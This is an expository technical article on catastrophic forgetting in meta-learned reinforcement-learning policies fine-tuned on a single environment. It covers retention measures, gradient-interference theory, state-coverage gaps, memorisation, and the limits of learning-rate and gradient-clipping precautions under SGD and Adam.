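# Catastrophic forgetting when a meta-learned reinforcement-learning policy is fine-tuned on one environment

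## Meta-learned policies, fine-tuning and forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of a neural network's earlier abilities when it is trained on something new. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its behaviour through trial, error and reward. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many environments so that it adapts quickly to the next one. Fine-tuning such an agent on the one environment where it has to work may improve it there but make it worse everywhere else. The agent may also lose its ability to adapt quickly, which was the purpose of the first training.

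### Environments, policies and returns

A four-legged robot might learn to walk in simulation on grass, gravel, ice and stairs, and then go to work in a single quarry. Each terrain is an environment. Formally, an environment consists of a set of states the robot can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward at every step, here perhaps for moving forward without falling. The policy is the function that maps what the robot observes to its actions. In current systems it is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, θ.

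One run from a starting position to a fixed end is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards r along it, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that training tries to raise as the expected return:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The robot cannot calculate J directly because it has no model of the ground's physics. A policy-gradient method uses the episodes the robot has just walked to estimate the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise J fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in that direction, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α is the learning rate. This produces a slightly different policy, so the robot collects fresh episodes before the next step. During fine-tuning in the quarry, all the episodes come from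 there, so the estimate does not reflect performance on ice or grass.

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy on tasks drawn from a collection of environments, called the task distribution. An inner loop adapts the policy to one task, and an outer loop adjusts the starting point or the network so that the inner loop gives better results on average across the collection. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) sorts the main methods into two families, according to whether the inner loop changes weights or only memory.

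### Adapting by gradient and adapting by memory

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method of the first family, MAML. It looks for initial weights from which one or a few gradient steps suffice. For a task i with expected return $J_i$, the inner step is

$$\theta_i' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)$$

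and the outer step changes the initial weights so that the adapted ones do better:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i J_i(\theta_i')$$

Here β is a second learning rate. (Finn and colleagues write both formulas with minus signs because they use a loss, which is the negative return.) Since $\theta_i'$ contains a gradient, the outer step requires the gradient of a gradient. Finn and colleagues aim for a model that is "easy to fine-tune".

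The outer sum scores each adapted copy only on the task it was adapted to, so it doesn't measure how well the copy adapted to ice would walk on grass. This does no harm in MAML's normal use, because every new task starts again from the stored θ. It can cause problems when an operator trains for hundreds of steps instead of a few and keeps the result as the robot's only policy.

Memory-based policies adapt with their weights fixed. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one time step to the next. Its inputs included its last action and the reward that followed. This design is usually called RL². Training maximises reward across many tasks, and the network learns to use its hidden state to identify the current task.

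Wang and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in a small experiment with a network that chose between two slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out, making 100 pulls per episode. After 20,000 training episodes, they fixed the network's weights and tested it on 300 new episodes. It lost less reward to poor choices than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, the optimal strategy for this problem. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance.

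Newer systems often replace the hidden state with a long record of recent experience, called the context. This approach is known as in-context reinforcement learning. Run and Ding (2026) write such a policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$ in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, where the action depends on the observation $o_t$ and the context $C_t$, while θ stays fixed. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) built a walking policy of this kind in *LocoFormer*. They trained it in simulation on randomly generated robot bodies and kept its memory across falls, so that a failed first attempt could improve the second.

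The boundary between the families is not perfectly sharp. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network as its memory and updates it with gradient steps during an episode. But these fast weights reset with every episode, and the slow weights around them stay fixed at test time. The fine-tuning that matters for forgetting is further gradient training of the slow weights.

### Why anyone fine-tunes such a policy

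A policy that adapts through memory can adjust in seconds without the risk of changing its weights, but this in-context adaptation is most dependable near the training task distribution. In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) compared adaptive walking policies in simulation after training on flat ground with varied mass, friction and motor strength. RMA, which infers the conditions from recent experience without changing its weights, did well on similar flat ground but poorly on rugged or icy ground, and more data could not improve it. An ordinary policy kept improving on all three types of ground when they continued to train its weights. On a real A1 robot, a pacing gait became steady on a lawn after less than two hours of operation, when previously the robot had barely moved forward or had fallen.

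In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) tested RL² and VariBAD on tasks outside the training distribution. VariBAD is a memory-based method that forms an explicit belief about the current task. The researchers ran each method both with fixed weights and with all weights training on the new task. A score of 1 means the adapted policy matches one trained on that task from scratch, and a score of 0 means it does no better than an untrained network.

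| Policy | Finding a goal on a circle | The same with sparse reward | Running at a new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| RL², fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| VariBAD, fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The memory-based policies were nearly useless with fixed weights, and sometimes did worse than an untrained network. Fine-tuning recovered most of the lost performance, except where rewards were so sparse that the policies rarely received one to learn from. The scores cover only the new task, so they don't show how fine-tuning affected performance on the old ones.

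In-context adaptation has improved since then. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe recent agents that generalise well beyond their training tasks, though they list why this happens as an open problem. The gap has not closed, however. On Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm skills, Najar and colleagues report a success rate of over 50% on task families held out of training, which is good by the field's standards but poor for a robot in practical use.

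The other motive for fine-tuning is specialisation. A policy for many terrains has to allow for all of them, and *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) argues that this can reduce agility and produce awkward movement. The possible gain from fine-tuning depends on the policy. Liu and colleagues tested theirs on ten simulated robots that were not used in its training, scoring progress towards a goal from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.96 initially and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for expert policies trained on each robot. For most of those robots, fine-tuning could add almost nothing. On TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, the policy reached 0.96 after practice and the expert 1.00, so there was slightly more to gain.

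Fine-tuning on one environment differs from continuing to meta-train on a new collection of environments. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has learned to adapt to the cities of one country and then meta-trains on many cities of another. The variety of cities still requires the car to adapt, whereas a robot that trains only in a single quarry has no such variety.

### Three things a policy can lose

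The most familiar loss is performance on earlier tasks, as when the robot returns from the quarry and slips on ice it used to cross. The dissertation *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) describes a related case in which fine-tuning degraded the natural gait that a humanoid had acquired in pre-training. Losing earlier skills matters if the robot will move to another site or if one policy has to serve several sites, but it may not matter at all if the robot will never leave the quarry. An operator who knows when the robot will move can easily store the original weights and reload them. This works less well when conditions change without notice.

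A policy can also lose the ability to adapt to new tasks. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* (2020) says fine-tuning should make progress without "completely destroying the meta-learned knowledge about the task distribution". MAML stores that knowledge in the initial weights, and RL² stores it in the weights that control how the hidden state responds to experience. After fine-tuning, the robot might still cross grass and ice reasonably well but need far longer than before to learn to cross sand. Staying in one place protects the robot less from the effects of this loss, because a quarry can flood, a joint can wear or a load can shift. If conditions will never change, the robot doesn't need this ability either.

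The third loss concerns skills that the robot will need later in the deployment environment itself. Suppose the quarry begins with loose scree and has a metal staircase at the far end. The robot arrives able to climb stairs but falls on the scree, so it practises only on scree for a long time. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) calls regions like these CLOSE and FAR. Training on CLOSE interferes with the network's behaviour on FAR, so the robot has to relearn how to climb stairs when it reaches them. This loss matters even if the robot will never leave the quarry, because it lowers the return that fine-tuning was supposed to raise. The robot avoids it only if it practises on the whole environment from the start.

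Authors do not always distinguish these losses. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term catastrophic forgetting when ordinary reinforcement-learning fine-tuning makes a real robot's performance on the new task collapse. A better name for that outcome is negative adaptation, an adaptation step that leaves the policy worse on the task it was meant for. The loss of pretrained skills may well be the cause, but a falling score on the new task cannot establish that, and it does not measure performance on the old terrains.

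### Measuring what remains

Retention is a before-and-after difference. If $p_i$ is the average return or success rate on an earlier task i, then

$$\text{retention}_i = p_i(\text{after fine-tuning}) - p_i(\text{before fine-tuning})$$

Zero means the policy performs as well on the old task as it did before, and a negative number means forgetting. A positive number means the new training helped with the old task, an effect that *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as backward transfer. Some works reverse the sign. For example, *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts the later score from the earlier one, so a positive number there means forgetting.

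The same subtraction works for the other two losses with the right choice of p. For the ability to adapt, p is performance on unfamiliar tasks after the same fixed amount of practice before and after fine-tuning, such as one MAML step or three episodes of memory. To measure skills needed later on site, the tester starts the robot at the foot of the staircase instead of waiting for it to get there.

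Retention means little without the gain on the new task, because a policy can avoid forgetting by learning nothing. Suppose that before fine-tuning the robot succeeds on 90% of its old terrains and 40% of the time in the quarry. Cautious fine-tuning changes these rates to 89% and 43%, while more aggressive fine-tuning changes them to 75% and 85%. The cautious run retains much more, but the robot still fails in the quarry more often than not. *RL's Razor* (2025) therefore plots new-task performance against earlier-task performance and compares training methods along the frontier, the set of results where any further gain would mean more forgetting. By that standard, a precaution works if it preserves more at an equal gain. If it only stops the robot earlier on the same curve, training for less time would have given the same result.

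Low starting scores mislead in a similar way. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) points out that a method that never learned a task has little to forget, so it scores well on forgetting. The paper therefore counts only tasks on which the agent had reached a set level of competence, and expresses the drop relative to that level.

Three precautions are common. A lower learning rate scales down every gradient step by the same factor. Gradient-norm clipping shortens only gradients whose length exceeds a threshold, without changing their direction. A restricted update schedule limits which weights training changes, or when, how often or for how long it changes them. For example, Levy and colleagues update only the part of their model that predicts motion, and *SLowRL* (2026) confines a walking robot's fine-tuning to rank-1 corrections, the simplest kind of change to a weight matrix. None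 of these precautions measures what the old policy could do, whereas a retention loss, an extra training term, directly penalises departure from that policy or its weights.

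## Theory: why training on one environment erases wider learning

The objective for fine-tuning in the quarry has no term for performance on ice or grass, so training can change the weights the robot relies on for those surfaces. These changes do harm when the old and new tasks need the shared weights to move in conflicting directions.

### The effect of one step on an old task

The calculation is easier with losses than with returns, so let L = −J. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss in the quarry and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient of the loss on ice, both at the current weights. Fine-tuning moves the weights by $-\alpha g_{\text{new}}$. For a small step, the old loss changes by its slope times that movement:

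$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} = -\alpha \, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + O(\alpha^2)$$

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. The last term stands for effects that shrink with the square of the learning rate. The step helps on ice as well as in the quarry if the inner product is positive, but makes the robot worse on ice if it is negative.

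Suppose the policy has only two weights, with a loss gradient of (3, 1) on the quarry task and (−2, 1) on the ice task. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step of training on the quarry lowers the quarry loss by about 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.10. The inner product of the two gradients is −6 + 1 = −5, so the same step raises the ice loss by about 0.05. The change to the second weight lowers both losses, but the change to the first raises the ice loss by a larger amount.

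*Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) states this formula as a theorem about fine-tuning on a specialist domain. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) calls a step "interference" if it raises an old task's loss and "synergy" if it lowers it. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) uses the same expansion to identify the facts a language model is most likely to lose, which are those it has mastered whose gradients point most strongly against the new training. None of these papers covers meta-learned policies, but the formula follows from ordinary calculus and holds for any policy whose expected return varies smoothly with its weights. In reinforcement learning, the robot has only a noisy estimate of $g_{\text{new}}$, so the effects of individual steps will scatter around the predicted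 value.

A weight that only one of the two tasks uses adds nothing to the inner product of their gradients. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) therefore proposes rewarding large inner products during the original training, so that the network shares weights where tasks agree and uses separate weights where they conflict. A walking policy can separate its weights only to a limited extent, because it drives the same motors on every terrain.

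In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) trained small image classifiers to tell apart one pair of classes and then another. On handwritten digits, accuracy on the first pair fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points when every pair had its own two outputs, and by 35.0 points when all pairs shared the same two. In one run with shared outputs, accuracy on the old pair dropped from 99% to about 16% while the network learned the new pair within tens of steps. The robot's shared motors make its situation more like the shared-output arrangement, though a digit classifier differs greatly from a walking policy.

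Meta-training involves the same conflicts between tasks, so it may seem odd that it doesn't cause the same forgetting. The difference is that every old task contributes its own gradient. If a training step follows the sum of the gradients from all terrains, the loss on ice changes by approximately

$$-\alpha\left(\lVert g_{\text{ice}}\rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq \text{ice}} g_{\text{ice}} \cdot g_j\right)$$

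The first term in the brackets is the squared length of the ice gradient, which is never negative. It always contributes to improvement on ice, and it grows if training on the other terrains makes the robot worse there and the slope steepens. Fine-tuning in the quarry removes this term and keeps only one of the cross terms, so nothing corrects a decline in performance on ice.

### When the old task is already well learned

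The first-order formula explains the direction of the harm better than its size. Meta-training that has converged brings the gradient of the average loss close to zero. A very small step in the quarry then leaves average performance across the task distribution almost unchanged, because losses on some terrains offset gains on others. Larger movements still do damage, because the old loss curves upwards around its minimum. If δ is the total change in the weights and H is the matrix that describes this curvature, then

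$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx g_{\text{old}} \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Kwapong measured both terms after 20 steps on the new task. In networks that had learned the old task well, the slope term made up 10% to 35% of the two terms' combined size, and the curvature term made up the rest. A network that had only half learned the old task had a much larger remaining gradient, and the slope term's share was 57% with separate outputs and 23% with shared ones.

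*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) considers a simplified case in which the model's features stay fixed, only the final layer trains, the loss is squared, and the old task has converged. Forgetting then equals the curvature term exactly, and only movement in directions that the old task uses contributes to it. If a solution to the new task lies in the unused directions, the model can learn it without forgetting anything. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't look for such a solution, because its objective doesn't distinguish updates that preserve the old task from updates that damage it. In a deep policy the features change too, so the exact result no longer holds.

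Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, extend the calculation to a long run of training without assuming a simple bowl-shaped loss. For one new task and N steps at a constant learning rate, their result bounds the expected rise in the old training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L_{\text{old}}] \le -\alpha \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \mathbb{E}\left[g_{\text{old}}(\theta_t) \cdot g_{\text{new}}(\theta_t)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\alpha^2 M^2 N$$

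M is the maximum length of a gradient, and κ limits how fast gradients change as the weights move. The sum uses the gradients at every point along the path, and two tasks' gradients may agree at first but conflict later, or the reverse. In the image-classification experiments, the measured sum was large and positive under a constant learning rate, especially for the earliest tasks, which on its own would have predicted that the old tasks improved. Even when the learning rate decayed within each task, the sum still differed visibly from the actual change in loss, so the sign of the inner product is a poor guide to forgetting over a whole run.

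The argument about a zero average gradient applies most directly to a policy like RL², because meta-training evaluates its weights without adapting them first. MAML evaluates the weights after an adaptation step, so its starting weights need not minimise the loss on any individual terrain. The gradients at those starting weights can be large, so the slope term may matter from the first step of fine-tuning.

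### The agent learns only from where it goes

A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own training data, whereas in supervised learning somebody chooses the data in advance. Each state contributes to the gradient only if the current policy reaches it, so the agent can stop training a skill even when the deployment environment requires it.

The robot that can climb the staircase but falls on the scree has what *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* calls a state coverage gap. The paper also describes an imperfect cloning gap, in which the policy is reasonably good everywhere, but small errors accumulate and it rarely gets far. A robot with a 1% chance of falling at each step completes a 100-step approach to the staircase 37% of the time, and one with a 2% chance completes it only 13% of the time. A robot that often falls on the approach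 spends most of its training there, and correcting a small fault in that part of the task can make it worse at climbing. The paper reports both kinds of gap in experiments on computer games and simulated robot arms.

The same paper includes an example with only two weights, called AppleRetrieval, which is small enough to work out by hand. An agent starts at home, walks M squares to the right to fetch an apple, and walks back. A move in the correct direction earns 1, a move in the wrong direction costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 moves. The agent observes a single number o, which is −c on the way out and +c on the way back. It moves right with probability

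$$p(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot o + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The quantity inside σ is the logit, and raising it makes the agent more likely to move right. The agent should move right on the way out, where the logit is −cw + b, and left on the way back, where it is cw + b.

The pretrained policy has learned only the return trip. Training on that trip lowers w and b from zero in the ratio c to 1, so with c = 0.5 they might reach w = −1 and b = −2. The policy then makes the correct return move 92% of the time, but it also moves left 82% of the time on the outward trip. It therefore almost never reaches the apple, and fine-tuning begins with outward moves alone.

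Each of these moves changes the weights in the same direction, because a move right is rewarded and becomes more likely, while a move left is penalized and becomes less likely. The outward logit rises fastest in the direction (−c, 1), so an accumulated step of size S changes w to w − cS and b to b + S. This raises the outward logit by S(1 + c²), as it should, but it also raises the return logit by S(1 − c²), which must stay low for the return trip.

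| Accumulated step S | w | b | Correct outward move | Correct return move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | −3 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

By the last row, the agent makes the outward trip almost perfectly but moves the wrong way on most steps of the return. The policy has enough capacity for both trips, since with w = −6 and b = 0 it would make the correct move 95% of the time in each direction. Training on both trips would favour weights like these, but training on the outward trip alone doesn't distinguish them from weights that fail on the return.

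The factor 1 − c² is the inner product of (−c, 1) and (c, 1), the gradients of the two logits with respect to w and b. The trips need their logits to move in opposite directions, so they interfere whenever c is less than 1. Changing b shifts both logits equally, so the policy can only distinguish the trips through w. At c = 1, the changes to w and b from outward practice have opposite effects on the return logit and cancel. Above 1, outward practice improves the return. In experiments with an apple 30 squares away, *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* found that smaller values of c made the pretrained policy rely more on its bias and forget more.

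The table assumes that the agent sees no return moves, which becomes less true as it improves. How much it forgets before it starts seeing them depends on the distance to the apple. Over 100 moves, an agent that moves right with probability p advances 100(2p − 1) squares on average. For an apple 30 squares away, this is enough once p reaches 0.65, when the correct return move still has a probability of 0.77. For an apple 90 squares away, p has to reach 0.95, and by then the return probability has fallen to 0.46. The experiments also show more forgetting at greater distances. The policy in this example is not meta-learned, but the mechanism needs only shared weights and a skill that the agent doesn't yet practise.

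### Why a constant task makes memory unnecessary

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain the way memory-based policies such as RL² adapt as an approximation to Bayesian inference. The network's memory keeps a summary of what has happened so far, and the network acts as if it had used that summary to work out the probability of each possible task τ:

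$$p(\tau \mid \text{history}) \propto p(\text{history} \mid \tau)\, p(\tau)$$

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) supports this account by comparing the internal states of trained recurrent agents with those of exact Bayesian ones. For reinforcement learning, *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) identifies the probability of each task, given experience so far, as the relevant information to remember about an unknown task.

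If the robot works only in the quarry, p(τ) is 1 for the quarry and 0 for every other task. The formula then gives the same answer for any history. Memory adds no information about which task the robot faces, so the weights can store the right behaviour directly.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained networks to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, the best prediction for the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which starts at 50% and moves towards the true rate. They then fine-tuned the networks on a single coin that landed heads 20% of the time. The best predictor for that coin is a constant 20%, and most methods of weight tuning performed very well on it. A network that had become this constant predictor would still predict 20% after a thousand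 flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, while the original network would predict close to 80%.

The constant predictor is also better on the coin it was made for, because it doesn't need early flips to find out which coin it has. Training therefore favors moving knowledge from memory into the weights. This pressure may be stronger in reinforcement learning, where finding out which task one faces can reduce reward. The network that Wang and colleagues trained on slot machines had to try both arms to learn which paid better. If the same arm were always better, pulling the other would lower the return, so fine-tuning would discourage it. The policy could then stop gathering the experience its memory needs, even if it could still interpret that experience correctly.

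The argument has two limits. First, a real quarry isn't perfectly constant, and memory remains useful if the ground is sometimes wet or if the robot has to remember something its sensors can no longer detect. Genewein and colleagues also tuned their networks to an even mixture of a 20% coin and an 80% coin, where the best predictor has to use the earlier flips, though only to tell which of the two coins is in use. Second, a constant task makes memory unnecessary but doesn't require the network to lose it. Long runs of heads are rare with a 20% coin, so a network could predict 20% after ordinary histories and still respond correctly to a long run.

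*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses when stored answers replace the use of context. Its model contains one predictor that memorises an answer for each input and another that copies answers from the context, and it learns which to use for each input. The memorising predictor improves as an input recurs, and its excess error shrinks roughly as log N / N after N examples. The copying predictor has a minimum error that depends on how much irrelevant material the context contains. If an input recurs often enough and its answer is predictable enough, the model comes to rely on the memorising predictor. In an experiment, fine-tuning the language model Gemini Nano 1 on facts to memorise reduced its ability to learn from context. However, the researchers found examples in which the use of context persisted when both predictors could do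 equally well.

A single deployment environment provides this repetition. But the model in this analysis makes a separate choice for each input, so memorising the answer to one doesn't affect how it treats the others. A policy network shares its weights across inputs, so a change made for the quarry may also affect how the robot uses its memory on sand.

### A case with an exact solution

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) calculate what happens to those shared weights in a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. Each task is a hidden vector u with d components, and the correct answer to an input x is u · x plus noise. The prompt contains n solved examples from the task and a new input to answer. The model has to infer u from the examples, which is a simple form of in-context adaptation.

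A transformer compares the items in its prompt through query and key matrices and reads information from them through a value matrix. Lee and colleagues use linear attention, which makes the calculation tractable, and combine the query and key matrices into one. Without the blocks that stay at zero, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\left(v \cdot x_i + a\,y_i\right)\left(q + x_i^{\top} K x\right)$$

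The last item in the sum is the new input itself, with its unknown answer set to 0. The first bracket is what the model reads from an item, and v and a are parts of the value matrix. The second bracket determines how much that item counts. Its matrix K compares each example with the new input, while q gives every item the same weight.

After pretraining on many tasks, v and q are zero, a is 1, and K performs the comparison. For inputs with standardised, uncorrelated components, the prediction is the average of $y_i (x_i \cdot x)$. With many examples, the prediction approaches u · x for any task. Without examples, the model always predicts 0, because its input contains no information about u.

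Lee and colleagues then fine-tune the model on one target task, $u_0$, using prompts that contain no examples. The table gives the errors for their four training regimes with no noise, ten input components and a signal of 1. In this setting, a model that always predicts 0 has an error of 1. "Many examples" means the limit as the number of examples grows, and the opposite task is $-u_0$.

| Training | No examples, target task | Many examples, target task | Many examples, opposite task |
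|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights, without examples | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix only, without examples | 0.143 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Value matrix only, with and without examples | 0.143 | 0 | 0.020 |

After full fine-tuning, the model gives a perfect answer without examples but useless answers with them, even on the task it was trained for. In the formula, training stores $u_0$ in v, sets q to a constant and reduces K to zero, so a prompt containing only x produces $u_0 \cdot x$. If K were not zero, it would multiply this stored answer by a number that varies with x. But with K at zero, the model no longer weights examples by their relevance to the new input. It averages them all equally, and since the inputs are centred on zero, the average tends to 0. On the opposite task without examples, the error is 4 because the model gives the answer with the wrong sign.

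Updating only the value matrix leaves K intact. The model still stores part of the answer in v, but K now multiplies it by $x \cdot x$, which fluctuates around 10 and causes the remaining error of 2/(d + 4) = 0.143. When the prompt contains examples, the stored vector adds a small bias of $u_0/(d+4)$ to a comparison that otherwise works as before, for an error of 1/(d + 4)², or 0.005. Adding prompts with examples from the target task lets training cancel that bias on the target. The bias doubles on the opposite task, which raises the error there fourfold to 0.020. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, likewise find in linear models that freezing shared weights can cause less forgetting than retraining everything if the tasks are close together.

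Lee and colleagues checked their calculation by training the simplified model, and its errors matched the predicted ones. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on humanities questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. Training on prompts without examples improved accuracy on such prompts but reduced it on prompts with seven examples. Value-only training gave a similar improvement and preserved accuracy with examples. When they added prompts with examples to the value-only training, accuracy with examples rose on humanities questions but fell on science and technology questions.

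This is supervised regression with known answers, so extending the result to reinforcement learning is an inference. Another important difference is that full fine-tuning in the table never shows the model a solved example, whereas a robot's memory begins to fill as soon as it moves. A closer comparison is another of their experiments, which trained all the weights on the target task both with and without examples. When given examples, the model then performed well on the target task but worse on the opposite task. Similarly, a fine-tuned robot might still use its memory well in the quarry but become worse at using it elsewhere, and no test in the quarry would detect that loss.

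MAML is less exposed to this failure because an outside procedure adapts the network, so the network doesn't have to contain the rule for adapting. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, studied a related problem that arises during meta-training. If one function can solve all the training tasks without using the data supplied for each, the learner may memorise that function. For example, a network trained to estimate the orientation of a few known objects can memorise each object's reference position and ignore the examples. It then fails on a new object, whose reference position it can learn only from examples.

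They found this both in MAML and in methods that summarise the data in a context, and performance on new tasks was sometimes near random. A single deployment environment is an extreme case of the same condition, because one function is always enough to solve it. After memorisation, a context-based network has not learned to use its summary of the new data. MAML can still take gradient steps on that data, but they start from weights that no longer suit rapid learning.

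## Theory: what smaller, clipped or fewer updates can limit

Fine-tuning raises the loss on the old task by moving the weights in directions that task depends on. One precaution is to keep the weights close to their starting point. A lower learning rate, gradient-norm clipping and fewer updates can each reduce how far the weights move. Whether this reduces forgetting depends on the optimiser and on whether the policy still learns the new task.

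### How clipping limits distance

Gradient-norm clipping replaces a gradient g with

$$\hat g = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

where c is the threshold. The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so a threshold of 0.5 shrinks it to (0.3, 0.4). The gradient (0.1, 0.2) is shorter than the threshold and stays as it is. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed this rule because gradients in recurrent networks can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, and one huge step can then undo earlier progress. They concluded that clipping "solves an optimization issue and does not act as a regularizer". Preserving earlier skills was not their aim.

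Under plain gradient descent, clipping does limit movement. Each step has length α‖ĝ‖, which is at most αc, and the straight line between two points is never longer than the path between them. After N steps at a constant learning rate,

$$\lVert\theta_N-\theta_0\rVert \le \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\alpha\lVert\hat g_t\rVert \le N\alpha c$$

With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a clipping threshold of 0.5, each step moves the weights by at most 0.00005, so 1,000 steps move them by at most 0.05 and 10,000 steps by at most 0.5. They move the full 0.5 only if every gradient's length reaches the threshold and all the gradients point the same way. If the directions were random, the typical distance after 10,000 steps would be at most about 0.005, because random steps mostly cancel.

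Fewer updates reduce N, a lower learning rate reduces α, and clipping sets c. The limit grows as long as training continues, and training with a tenth of the learning rate for ten times as many steps leaves it at 0.5.

### Why a short distance can still change behaviour

A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over a million weights is 0.0005 per weight. Suppose one output of the network is a weighted sum of a million inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. If the changes to the weights have random signs, the output typically shifts by about 0.5. If every change has the same sign as its input, the output shifts by 500. Gradient steps are closer to the second case than random changes are, because they are computed to change the outputs.

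Curvature similarly affects how much the old loss rises. Where the old task's gradient is zero, moving a distance of 0.5 in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½ × λ × 0.5², or 0.125λ. The same movement limit therefore allows a rise of about 0.125 in a direction with curvature 1 and about 12.5 in a direction with curvature 100.

Recurrent networks can change even more abruptly, which matters for policies like RL² that adapt through a hidden state. Pascanu and colleagues discuss a network with a single hidden unit, a recurrent weight of 5 and an adjustable bias b. If the unit uses the sigmoid function σ, its state follows the rule

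$$x \leftarrow 5\,\sigma(x) + b$$

At b = −2.35, the unit can store a low value because a state of −1.12 stays the same indefinitely. At b = −2.34, this resting point no longer exists, and the same state climbs to 2.13 over the next hundred or so steps, so changing one weight by 0.01 has erased a memory. Most small changes do not do this, because behaviour usually varies smoothly with the weights and jumps only at certain critical values. But an operator who limits how far the weights can move cannot tell from that limit whether they can reach a critical value.

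### Why the limit fails under Adam

Many reinforcement-learning systems use the optimiser Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined an update that keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

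The full algorithm also corrects both averages during the first steps, when they are still close to their initial value of zero. The constant ε, by default $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero.

If every gradient becomes ten times smaller, m becomes ten times smaller and v a hundred times smaller, so the ratio of m to the square root of v stays the same. Kingma and Ba point out that the learning rate roughly limits how far each weight moves in one step. Over 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.0001, each weight can move by about 1. A million weights can therefore move a total distance of about 1,000 whatever the clipping threshold, compared with 0.5 under clipped gradient descent.

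*Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (2020) derives that once the clipping threshold is below the length of every gradient, lowering it further rescales all the gradients equally, and Adam cancels the change. *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD* (2022) describes a test on a 16-layer language model with a clipping threshold of 0.25. Clipping occurred in every batch, but the final training loss was 2.79 with clipping and 2.76 without.

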